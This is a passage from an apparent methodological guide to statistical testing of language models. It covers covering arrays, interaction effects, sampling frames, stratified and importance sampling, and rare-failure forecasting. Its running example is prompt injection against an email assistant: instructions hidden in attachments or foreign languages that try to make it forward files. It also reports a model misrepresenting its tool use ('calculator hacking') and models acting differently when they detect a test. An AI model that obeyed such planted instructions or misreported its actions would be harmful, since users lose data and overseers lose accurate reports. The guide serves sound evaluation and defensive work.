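The promise depends on that condition, and the evidence for it comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* contains no comparable count for language models. Even in conventional systems, it may take more than *t* factors to trigger a fault, which is why *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) treats covering arrays as a supplement to other techniques, such as uniform random testing.

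The meaning of "pairwise" also depends on how the tester defines the factors. Wan and Wang applied five kinds of damage at four strengths to the image, and five kinds of edit at four strengths to the question. Treating "image variant" and "question variant" as two factors with 20 levels each requires all 400 combinations for pairwise coverage, while treating kind and strength as separate factors gives four factors and requires only 25. A tester could truthfully report full pairwise coverage either way, so a report should list the factors and levels next to the coverage figure.

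Conventional software gives the same output each time, so a single run of a failing combination exposes the fault, but a language model might fail on it only sometimes. If a combination makes the model fail in 30% of runs, one run misses the problem 70% of the time, five runs miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs miss it about 3% of the time. A test design for language models may therefore need to repeat each combination several times.

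With 81 calls per inbox, the tester could run the nine prompts nine times each or run the full grid once. Each pair of levels gets nine trials either way. The full grid is usually better because it includes every combination and tests each pair in nine different settings. Repeating the nine prompts makes sense when the tester needs an accurate failure rate for those nine.

Some combinations make no sense, such as hiding an instruction in an attachment when another factor is set to "no attachment". *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid. The tester has to specify which combinations are invalid before generating the array, because deleting invalid rows afterwards can also remove valid pairs. The study lists ACTS and PICT among the programs that generate arrays.

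A team that already has a fixed set can measure its combinatorial coverage and add the missing combinations, as NIST suggests for old tests. For the 40 handwritten messages, the team would label each with its four levels, count how many of the 54 pairs occur, and write new messages to cover the rest.

### Covering arrays on language models

Few teams have tried covering arrays on language models. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts when they wrote *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025). *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn et al., 2023) treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the levels. The other attempt varied medical prompts.

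Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied answer order in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large public collection of exam questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders. They used six, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible relative order, and flagged a question if the model's choice changed in any of the six. On four subjects they also ran all 24 orders. With six orders, they found between 78% and 100% of the questions flagged using all 24, including 63 of 70 in business ethics.

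The rates are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they are now only of historical interest. The method also has a weakness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, whatever the order. The chance that it does so in the original and all six variants is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the test would flag about 30% of questions even though order had no effect. Only repeated runs of the original order can show how much of the flagged share comes from this random variation.

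Wan and Wang provide a harder test of covering arrays, because they ran every combination and could see what each selection missed. They tested four models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions under all 400 combinations of image damage and question edits. The results were clearest for the two Qwen models. Among the questions that each model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination of two changes, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined trials failed. Averaging over trials would therefore have made the models look almost perfect on these questions.

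With 25 extra trials per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions that had such a weak point. Uniform random choice would find about 43% to 44% on average. Running the strongest damage first found 65% to 68%, more than the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried, because the failures cluster at high strengths and most of an array's rows test lower ones. Still, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations failed at another point.

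When Wan and Wang reran the failures and comparable passes, about 90% of the failures recurred and less than 1% of the passes became failures, so chance explains little of the gap. The study concerns images and small models, so the percentages may not apply to text attacks. But it shows that full pairwise coverage can miss over 40% of the vulnerable questions.

### Checking that a variation preserved the task

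Some factors are meant to change the task. For example, forwarding a file and moving an appointment are different harms, so a difference in the model's results between them is a finding. Other factors, such as misspellings or rewording, should not change the task. If a rewording accidentally makes a question ambiguous, the tester can't learn anything about the model from a wrong answer.

One protection is to restrict what the renderer may edit. Wan and Wang's program never changes question words, negations, quantities, directions, words containing digits, or words shorter than four letters. Two people read 300 edited questions, spread evenly over the kinds and strengths of edit, and judged that all 300 kept their meaning. The 95% lower bound on the share of edits that keep the meaning is 98.7%, so up to about one edit in 77 could still be faulty.

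Free rewriting needs a stronger check. In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) tested models on counting problems, such as the number of ways to arrange books on a shelf under certain conditions. They first generated each problem in a formal language, so a solver could compute the exact answer, and then turned it into English with a stiff template. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the problem as a short story and translated the story back into the formal language, and the solver computed the answer again. Zhou and colleagues kept the story only if the two answers matched.

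They say this guarantees that both versions encode the same problem, which is slightly too strong. Two different problems can have the same answer, and a model that misreads its own story could supply a condition that the text had lost. The filter also favours stories that are easy for a language model to interpret. Still, the check catches most ways of dropping or altering a condition and needs no human reader.

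Attack prompts have no solver to check them, so for the email assistant, a fluent speaker should confirm that the foreign-language instruction still asks for the same file to go to the same address, and someone should open each attachment to confirm that it contains the text. It makes sense to check a random selection of passes as well as the failures, because a mistranslated instruction that the assistant ignores would otherwise count as a successful defence.

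### Main effects, interactions and spread

Covering arrays help testers find failures but do not explain them. *TestifAI* (2026) criticises earlier uses of these arrays in deep learning for pursuing diversity and coverage without modelling how combinations affect behaviour. A tester who has run the full grid can estimate these effects with simple averages.

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the score when it moves from one level to another, over all settings of the other factors. An interaction is the part of a result that the main effects do not explain. Suppose that the full grid gives these ASRs by attempt for two hiding places and two presentations:

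| | Plain request | Foreign language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Attachment | 15% | 60% | 37.5% |

Moving the instruction to an attachment adds 10 percentage points for a plain request and 50 for a foreign-language one, so the average of 30 describes neither. If the effects of the two changes added up, the last cell would be 5 + 10 + 5 = 20%. The other 40 points are the interaction, which gives the company a reason to examine how the assistant handles foreign-language attachments. Because percentages cannot rise above 100, analysts often add effects on the log-odds scale instead, as logistic regression does. That predicts 27% for the last cell, still far below the actual 60%.

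The nine-prompt array does not allow this analysis. Suppose the assistant fails only when an instruction to forward a file is in a foreign language. In the array, that combination occurs only in prompt 3, which also uses an attachment and a request to list tasks. One of the three attachment prompts would fail and none of the other six would, so attachments would look dangerous even though they played no part in the failure. The tester can find the cause by starting from prompt 3 and changing one factor at a time. With two alternative levels for each of four factors, this takes eight more prompts, each repeated a few times.

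Many reports also give the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst wordings' scores. The spread is a useful warning, but it exaggerates the effect of wording. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% under each of 20 wordings, and the tester measures each wording on its own 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the spread will average about 15 points by chance alone. Using the same questions for every wording reduces this chance spread, and so do repeated runs.

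The tester can also run the original wording many times and compare the spread of those scores with the spread across wordings. Extra runs of the original are useful anyway, because every comparison uses it. With 25 variants and a fixed total number of runs, comparisons are most precise when the tester runs the original about five times as often as each variant. To measure the gap between the best and worst wordings, the tester can pick them using half of the questions and compare them on the other half.

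Cost becomes the main difficulty when there are many templates. With 100 templates and 500 questions, a full grid needs 50,000 replies. PromptEval, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole grid from a small part of it. In its simplest form it gives each template *i* a quality *θ<sub>i</sub>* and each question *j* a difficulty *β<sub>j</sub>*, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

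*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

The tester collects replies for some of the cells and fits the qualities and difficulties to them. The tester then fills in the missing cells with the predicted probabilities and averages over the questions to get a score for each template. A template that happened to be paired with hard questions is not penalized, because replies to the other templates show that the questions were hard. Maia Polo and colleagues reported accurate estimates of the distribution of scores over 100 templates on MMLU, using only as many replies as two ordinary runs. In the example above, that would be 1,000 replies, or ten per template, and a plain average of ten replies could have a standard error of up to 16 points.

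PromptEval needs fewer evaluations because it assumes that a template makes all questions easier or harder together. If one wording fails badly on a few questions and works well on the rest, estimates from its simplest statistical model will hide those failures. It is therefore better at estimating a typical score and its range than at finding rare, dangerous combinations.

### How much wording matters in 2026

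CombEval measures this on fairly recent models, using story versions of its problems. Zhou and colleagues randomly chose 300 of 661 problems that had passed the solver check and gave each model both the template and story versions. The last column, which can be calculated from the other three, is the share of problems that the model solved in exactly one version.

| Model | Template correct | Story correct | Both correct | Exactly one correct |
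|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.42% | 79.56% | 72.51% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.25% | 80.25% | 74.23% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.38% | 89.28% | 84.33% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.59% | 94.55% | 91.83% | 3.5% |

Rewording changed no model's average by more than two points, but it changed which problems some models solved. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each solved about one problem in seven under only one of the two wordings, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in their averages. GPT-5.5 was much steadier.

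Some of these changes would probably occur if the same model received the same wording twice, even at the temperature of zero that Zhou and colleagues used. Their comparison cannot separate this variation from the effect of wording. GPT-5.5's results also had less room to vary because it solved almost everything. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the stories that it later solved, which may have helped it.

These results concern mathematics with a single right answer. Refusal is a different behaviour, which developers train separately, and attackers often write hidden instructions to exploit wording. A company should not infer from GPT-5.5's steadiness on counting problems that its email assistant will respond the same way to every wording of an attack. It has to run the grid on the assistant to find out.

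### A guided sampler against a uniform one

When the grid is too large to run in full, a tester might first choose combinations at random and then favour the settings that have produced errors. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compares this approach with uniform sampling. The guided version is adaptive, although all its prompts come from a known grid.

The grid had three factors with three levels each, giving 27 cells per task. The format instruction was to answer directly, explain briefly, or check for a tempting shortcut. The distractor was an irrelevant number, a sentence suggesting a plausible but wrong shortcut, or nothing. The reading cue was to read the problem in the normal order, in reverse, or by alternating between parts, while the problem itself stayed the same. Li wrote 12 reasoning tasks by hand and later expanded the set to 18. A deterministic renderer turned each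 combination of task and cell into a prompt.

The uniform sampler chose every level with equal probability. The guided sampler kept a score *s* for each level and chose that level with probability proportional to 1 + *s*/*τ*, where *τ* fell from about 1 to 0.2 during the run. After each reply, the scores of the levels in that prompt moved 5% of the way towards 1 if the automatic check found a wrong answer, and 5% of the way towards 0 otherwise. Both samplers used the same tasks, models, settings and number of replies.

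An automatically detected mismatch counted as an error only after a reviewer confirmed that the prompt still posed the original task, that the program had read the model's final answer correctly, and that the answer was wrong. This review confirmed 61 of the 65 mismatches as errors. The other four were all problems with reading or formatting the answer, and none came from a prompt that had changed the task.

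| Test | Replies per sampler | Confirmed errors, guided | Confirmed errors, uniform | Distinct failing prompts found by both / guided only / uniform only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, three models | 135 | 15 | 17 | 9 / 1 / 3 |
| 18 tasks, one model | 45 | 2 | 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| 18 tasks, one model, all scores starting at zero | 96 | 13 | 11 | 11 / 1 / 0 |

In total, the guided sampler found 30 confirmed errors and the uniform sampler found 31, from 276 replies each. Li concludes that guidance showed no advantage, and the data don't support a stronger claim in either direction. The study was small, and its three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B) were small and old by 2026. In the first two tests, the reviewers could see which sampler had produced each row. The only two rows they rejected in those tests came from the guided sampler, but two rows are too few to suggest bias.

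The guided sampler also had little chance to learn. In the last test, each run lasted only 24 prompts. With the other scores at zero, a single error raised a level's score from 0 to 0.05 and its probability from 33.3% to at most 38.5%. The sampler learned about each factor separately and always drew tasks uniformly, so it could not concentrate on a hard task or a bad combination.

The overlap in the last row of the table suggests that the two samplers barely differed. The 18 tasks and 27 cells gave 486 possible prompts, of which 96 draws can cover at most a fifth. Two independent samplers should therefore have shared two or three of the 12 failing prompts, but these shared 11. Both used the same list of random seeds, so they probably sent many identical prompts. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about guidance in general. It is still useful for its procedure, which combines equal budgets,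 a uniform control, and an audit before anything counts as a failure.

Guidance did help Wan and Wang, who had far more data. They ranked the 400 combinations by how often each had made other models fail on other images, and ran the 25 riskiest first. This found about 80% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, 13 to 15 percentage points more than starting with the strongest damage. The ranking used no joint results from the model under test, so the prompts were still a fixed set that another team could store and rerun. Building the ranking from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 calls to other models for each split of the data. The ranking is worth using when a team has already run full grids on earlier models and needs to test a new one quickly.

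### The grid and real use

An average over a grid gives every cell the same weight, but some kinds of hostile mail are more common than others. Suppose the assistant obeys 2% of plain requests, 12% of mock system notices and 40% of foreign-language instructions. The average over the grid is 18%. If 90% of the hostile mail that the company receives uses plain requests, 8% uses notices and 2% uses a foreign language, the rate in actual use is about 3.6%. An attacker who knows the weakness will write every message in a foreign language and succeed 40% of the time. All three figures can be calculated from the same replies, but a report that gives only the 18% leaves out the rates the company is likely to ask about, which are the rate in actual use and the rate for an attacker who knows the weakness.

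If the company knows how common each level is, the tester can reweight the cells, but reweighting cannot correct for levels that nobody listed. If half of the hostile mail hides its instruction in a calendar invitation, a grid without calendar invitations can have 100% coverage and still miss that half. To find the missing levels, the tester needs messages from outside the grid, either drawn at random from real mail or written by an attacker who is not limited to the listed levels.

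## Sampled prompts: drawing from a population and estimating a rate

The company can learn from a grid or a handwritten set which hostile messages its email assistant obeys, but not how often the assistant will obey them in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, the tester has to draw prompts at random from a defined population. A random draw also lets the tester calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

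### Population, list, draw and interval

The company wants a rate for the hostile messages that will reach the assistant next year. Nobody can list those messages yet, so the tester needs a substitute list or generator, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Suppose the best available frame is the 24,000 messages with planted instructions that the company's mail filter quarantined last year.

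The quarantine contains only hostile messages that the filter caught, but most of the hostile messages the assistant reads will be ones the filter missed. A larger sample would not help, because it would still come only from the quarantine. The tester could add messages that employees reported after delivery. Either way, the report should describe the score as a rate for quarantined messages, not for hostile mail in general.

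To draw the sample, the tester puts the 24,000 messages in a fixed order, starts a random number generator from a seed, and takes the first 200 distinct positions it produces. The seed is a number that determines the generator's sequence, so a second team with the same seed, ordered list and software will draw the same 200 messages. The tester should choose the seed before the draw and record it. Otherwise, someone could try several seeds and report the most flattering sample.

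Suppose the assistant obeys 40 of the 200 messages. The estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 26% by the Wilson formula, which works better than the textbook "plus or minus two standard errors" when rates are near zero. The interval accounts for chance in which messages were drawn and for randomness in the assistant's replies, but not for the gap in the sampling frame or mistakes by the judge.

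A second draw will give a different score even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the true failure rate is 20%, the standard error of a score on 200 messages is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent draws has a standard error of √2 × 2.8 ≈ 4 points, so a gap of up to about 8 points is within the usual 95% range. A company that tested last month's version on one draw and this month's on another could see failures fall from 24% to 16% without any improvement. Halving this noise takes four times as many messages. Comparing two versions takes far fewer messages if the company runs both on the same draw and pairs the results.

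### This set or all similar prompts

A model's average score on a set of questions can estimate two quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but generalised accuracy needs a wider interval because it must account for the choice of questions.

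Suppose that 10% of the messages in the email assistant's population always make it fail, 20% do so half the time, and 70% never do, so the overall failure rate is 20%. The variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Of this, 0.11 comes from differences between messages and 0.05 from the assistant responding inconsistently to the same message. The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

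| Test | Rate on these messages | Rate in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 200 messages, one run each | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 200 messages, five runs each | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 messages, one run each | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Collecting five replies to each of the same 200 messages cuts the error for those messages by more than half, but barely reduces the error in the estimated population rate. If the company wants a population rate and has enough messages to draw from, it is much better to collect one reply to each of 1,000 different messages.

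Keller and colleagues tested methods for estimating these quantities on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gives intervals that are valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence does not show a difference across similar questions.

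Keller and colleagues also used generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields. The simplest such model works like PromptEval, but with a language model's ability in place of a template's quality. The "mixed" part treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals.

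The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, the questions differed less, but the models were less consistent on each one. Extra runs would therefore do more to steady a score on "Formal Fallacies", and extra questions would do more on "Penguins in a Table".

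The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. NIST claims the gain only for well-specified statistical models, whose formula and assumed distribution fit the data, and notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions. Generalised accuracy also treats the questions as representative of a larger universe, which is harder to check. Benchmark authors usually write or select their questions, so nothing guarantees that the questions are representative. A random draw from a stated frame provides that guarantee, but only for that frame.

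### Logs of real use

The most direct sampling frame for ordinary use is a record of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to forecast the behaviour of unreleased models. OpenAI draws user turns uniformly at random from an earlier model's traffic, keeps each conversation up to that turn, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model with fixed instructions then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast, which OpenAI checks after release by grading real traffic in the same way.

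The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The sampling frame excludes users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, employees, business accounts, outside developers' applications and conversations with file attachments. A company worried about instructions in attachments would therefore learn little from the study. A uniform draw of turns gives long conversations more weight than short ones and yields a rate per turn, which can differ from the rate per conversation or per user.

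When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the categories that both methods cover, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the Challenging Prompts 54%, which is close to chance. Both methods used real prompts, so the advantage probably comes from using a representative sample of them.

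For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and they were closer in 11 of 20 categories. They did better where rates changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

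Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. When the model uses tools, an accurate estimate therefore requires both a good sample of prompts and a harness that reproduces what those tools would have returned.

Another advantage of real prompts is that they rarely look like tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and sampling error does not account for that difference.

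Outsiders cannot draw new samples from OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That is a fairly modest loss of accuracy for a dataset that anyone can download, but the comparison covers only OpenAI's chat models, and usage elsewhere may resemble WildChat less.

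### Generators written in code

A procedural generator is a program that assembles a prompt from random choices. For the email assistant, it might choose a sender, a topic, an action and a hiding place, each with a stated probability. The program can also supply the correct answer, as with Zhou and colleagues' counting problems.

These generators let the tester closely control what varies. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests agents in Minecraft, a game that generates its worlds from a numerical seed. It fixes the world seed at 31, runs each agent with five seeds that control the agent's own randomness, and records checksums of the files. Every agent therefore starts in the same place with the same resources nearby. The scores measure how much an agent's results vary in that one world. To estimate its performance across Minecraft worlds, a tester would need to draw many world seeds.

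If a generator uses a single stream of random numbers, inserting a new message at position 10 may change every later message. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of optimisation programs, avoids this by deriving the seed for each test problem from a stable identifier, so each problem is the same whichever machine runs it and in whatever order. The method would work equally well for prompts.

The bias comes from the probabilities the author chose. If the code puts 30% of the planted instructions in attachments, the failure rate reflects that 30%, even if real attackers use attachments more or less often. As with a grid, anyone who has better figures for real mail can reweight the results, but reweighting can't cover attacks the author never thought of.

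### Prompts written by a language model

Language models can write more varied scenarios than a template can produce, and new ones for every test. Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, does this from a saved configuration file. The researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattery or sabotage, and may add example transcripts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom* that a model then works out what to measure and writes scenarios. An agent plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

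Anthropic calls Bloom's configuration file a "seed", but unlike a random seed, the same file produces different scenarios each time Bloom runs. Anthropic asks users to cite the file with every score and says this maintains reproducibility. The file lets a second team repeat the procedure and perhaps get a similar score, but not rebuild the prompts. For single-turn tests, however, users can configure Bloom to send identical prompts each time.

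Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, running three suites of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour, and found mostly small standard deviations between suites. Three suites are too few to measure the spread well. Even if the transcripts were independent, the score of a model with a true rate of 50% would vary by about 5 points from suite to suite by chance, and the scores of two such models, with 300 transcripts each, could differ by about 8 points by chance.

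Transcripts are not always independent. With a diversity setting of 0.2 for 50 tests, the model writes ten scenarios and four variations of each. If variations of the same scenario give similar results, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 50. In longer conversations, the scenarios are sampled but the messages are adaptive, because the agent responds to the target and tries to elicit the behaviour.

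The model chosen to write the prompts introduces a bias that nobody sets explicitly. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Changing the model that played the user also changed scores. On one trait, a normal model and one instructed to show the trait scored about one point apart when GPT-5 played the user, and about six points apart when other models did.

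These scenarios aren't drawn from a real population, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that the behaviour would occur in 30% of conversations with users. Comparisons between models seem more dependable. In a test of whether models favour themselves when making decisions, Anthropic found that absolute scores changed with the configuration, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models in every configuration.

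### Saving a draw and drawing again

The table lists what a second team needs for each source. In every case, the drawn prompts themselves are the most important item.

| Source | What to save besides the drawn prompts | What a second team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Date range, filters, ordering rule, seed and a checksum of the full list | Rerun the file; redraw only with access to the logs |
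| Code | Generator code, settings, seeds and the versions of its software libraries | Rebuild the file exactly, or draw new prompts from the same population |
| Hosted language model | Full instructions, model name and version, settings and date | Rerun the file; redraw only approximately, and only while the provider keeps the model |

A random seed alone is not enough to reproduce prompts written by a hosted model. Even if the service accepts a seed, the same seed can produce a different scenario because rounding differences and unannounced updates affect the writing model just as they affect the target model. Once the provider withdraws the writing model, the prompts can't be regenerated from any seed. Prompts generated by code are easier to reproduce, but a new version of a library can change how it turns a seed into random choices.

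The tester should reuse the saved draw to compare versions of a target or to verify a published score. A new draw is better once developers have tuned the target to the old prompts, or to check whether a finding depended on which prompts were drawn.

Another reason is a change in the population. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt could explain part of this variation, but the finding suggests that a sample of traffic can go out of date within a few months. The company should probably draw a new sample of hostile mail for each release decision and keep the old one for comparisons.

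Redrawing messages until the assistant passes is a form of cheating, even if unintentional. Suppose the company requires a failure rate of 15% or less and the true rate is 20%. The assistant will pass a single draw of 200 messages by luck less than 5% of the time, but it will pass at least one of five draws about one time in five. The tester should decide beforehand how many draws to make and report them all.

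### Oversampling the riskier prompts

A simple random draw contains few examples of anything uncommon. If the quarantined messages have the same mix as in the grid example (90% plain requests, 8% mock system notices and 2% in a foreign language), a draw of 200 will contain about four foreign-language messages, too few to estimate a rate for them.

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into groups and draws from each separately. If the draws are in proportion to the size of each group, the tester doesn't need to weight the results. *StatEval* (2025), a benchmark of statistics problems, stratifies by branch of statistics and academic level to draw 1,000 problems from a pool of 22,262. Its research section has 900 items, but these are easy, medium and hard versions of 300 theorems, so the confidence interval should treat each theorem as a cluster.

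If the tester draws more from some groups than their size warrants, weights have to correct for it. Suppose the tester takes 100 plain requests, 50 notices and 50 foreign-language messages, and an improved version of the assistant obeys 2, 6 and 20 of them. The raw failure rate is 28 out of 200, or 14%. Reweighting, as for the grid, gives an estimate for the population of

0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 12% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 3.6%.

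The standard error is about 1.3 points, the same as for a simple random draw of 200, and the tester now has a usable figure for foreign-language messages. But with only 20 plain requests and 90 of each other kind, the standard error would rise to about 2.8 points, because 20 messages would have to represent 90% of the mail.

Software engineers have long studied this trade-off in operational testing, which selects test cases according to how people are expected to use a system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling schemes on DistilBERT, a small model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Six used the model's confidence, or its uncertainty across the possible answers, to choose which reviews people should label.

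When each method selected 200 reviews from a set of 3,000, simple random sampling found about 20 errors on average. A stratified scheme guided by confidence found 79 but had the largest error in its accuracy estimates. The reason may be the same as in the example above, since the scheme favoured difficult reviews. DeepEST, which looks for failures as it samples and corrects for the unequal chances of selection, found 72, and its estimates lost much less accuracy. Simple random sampling was among the best methods for estimating accuracy alone.

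Asgari and colleagues tested one small model on one task, and a chatbot writing free text has no equally simple measure of confidence. Under these schemes, the sample also depends on the model being tested, so another model would receive different prompts. Others can check the estimate only if the tester saves each prompt's text and probability of selection.

### Failures too rare to appear

If the assistant obeys none of 300 messages, the true rate at which it obeys them could still be above zero. If that rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the upper 95% bound. In general, the bound after *n* prompts without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

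The same calculation gives the sample size needed to see a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test with 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Measuring the failure rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 100 failures, or a million prompts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

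Importance sampling reduces these numbers by drawing likely failures more often and giving each a smaller weight. Suppose one hostile message in 1,000 imitates the company's IT department, and the assistant obeys 10% of those. This weakness causes one failure in 10,000 messages. The tester draws 500 IT imitations and 500 other messages. Each imitation has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each other message has a weight of about 2. If 50 imitations succeed, the estimated failure rate from this weakness is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about 30,000 messages to be fairly sure of including even one such failure.

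But a single success among the other 500 messages would add 2 / 1,000, or 20 times the whole estimate. Even if none of them succeeds, the rule of three only limits their failure rate to about 0.6%. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known weakness precisely but provide little evidence about unknown ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the general problem under-coverage. When the altered distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure, the few that appear have very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable.

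According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real mail.

Most recent work instead keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random replies will be harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw replies from a version of the model altered to produce harmful ones more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. On five open models, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. The estimates used to check the method came from 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt, so they can't confirm rates far below one in 10,000.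 The method also needs the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. They use the model's internal state to guide this, so the method also requires access to the model's internals.

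An accurate probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate across a population of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate the population's rate, the tester still has to sample prompts and combine their probabilities.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples. They estimate the chance that each test prompt produces the behaviour, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from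 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

The main test used model-written requests for information about dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst-case probability among 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but an error of a factor of ten in either direction could still change a release decision.

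Because the trend depends on ten prompts, one unusual prompt can change the forecast, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the trend holds. Angell and colleagues applied a related method to 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but a random split probably put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which would make the task easier than predicting responses to new requests.

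Jones and colleagues also drew their test and "deployment" prompts from the same distribution, so their results show only that the method can handle a larger number of prompts. They note that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. If an attacker reads the email assistant's replies and rewrites each message in response, the messages no longer come from the population the tester sampled, and the estimated rate may not apply to them.

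## Adaptive attackers: how a program or person searches for failing prompts

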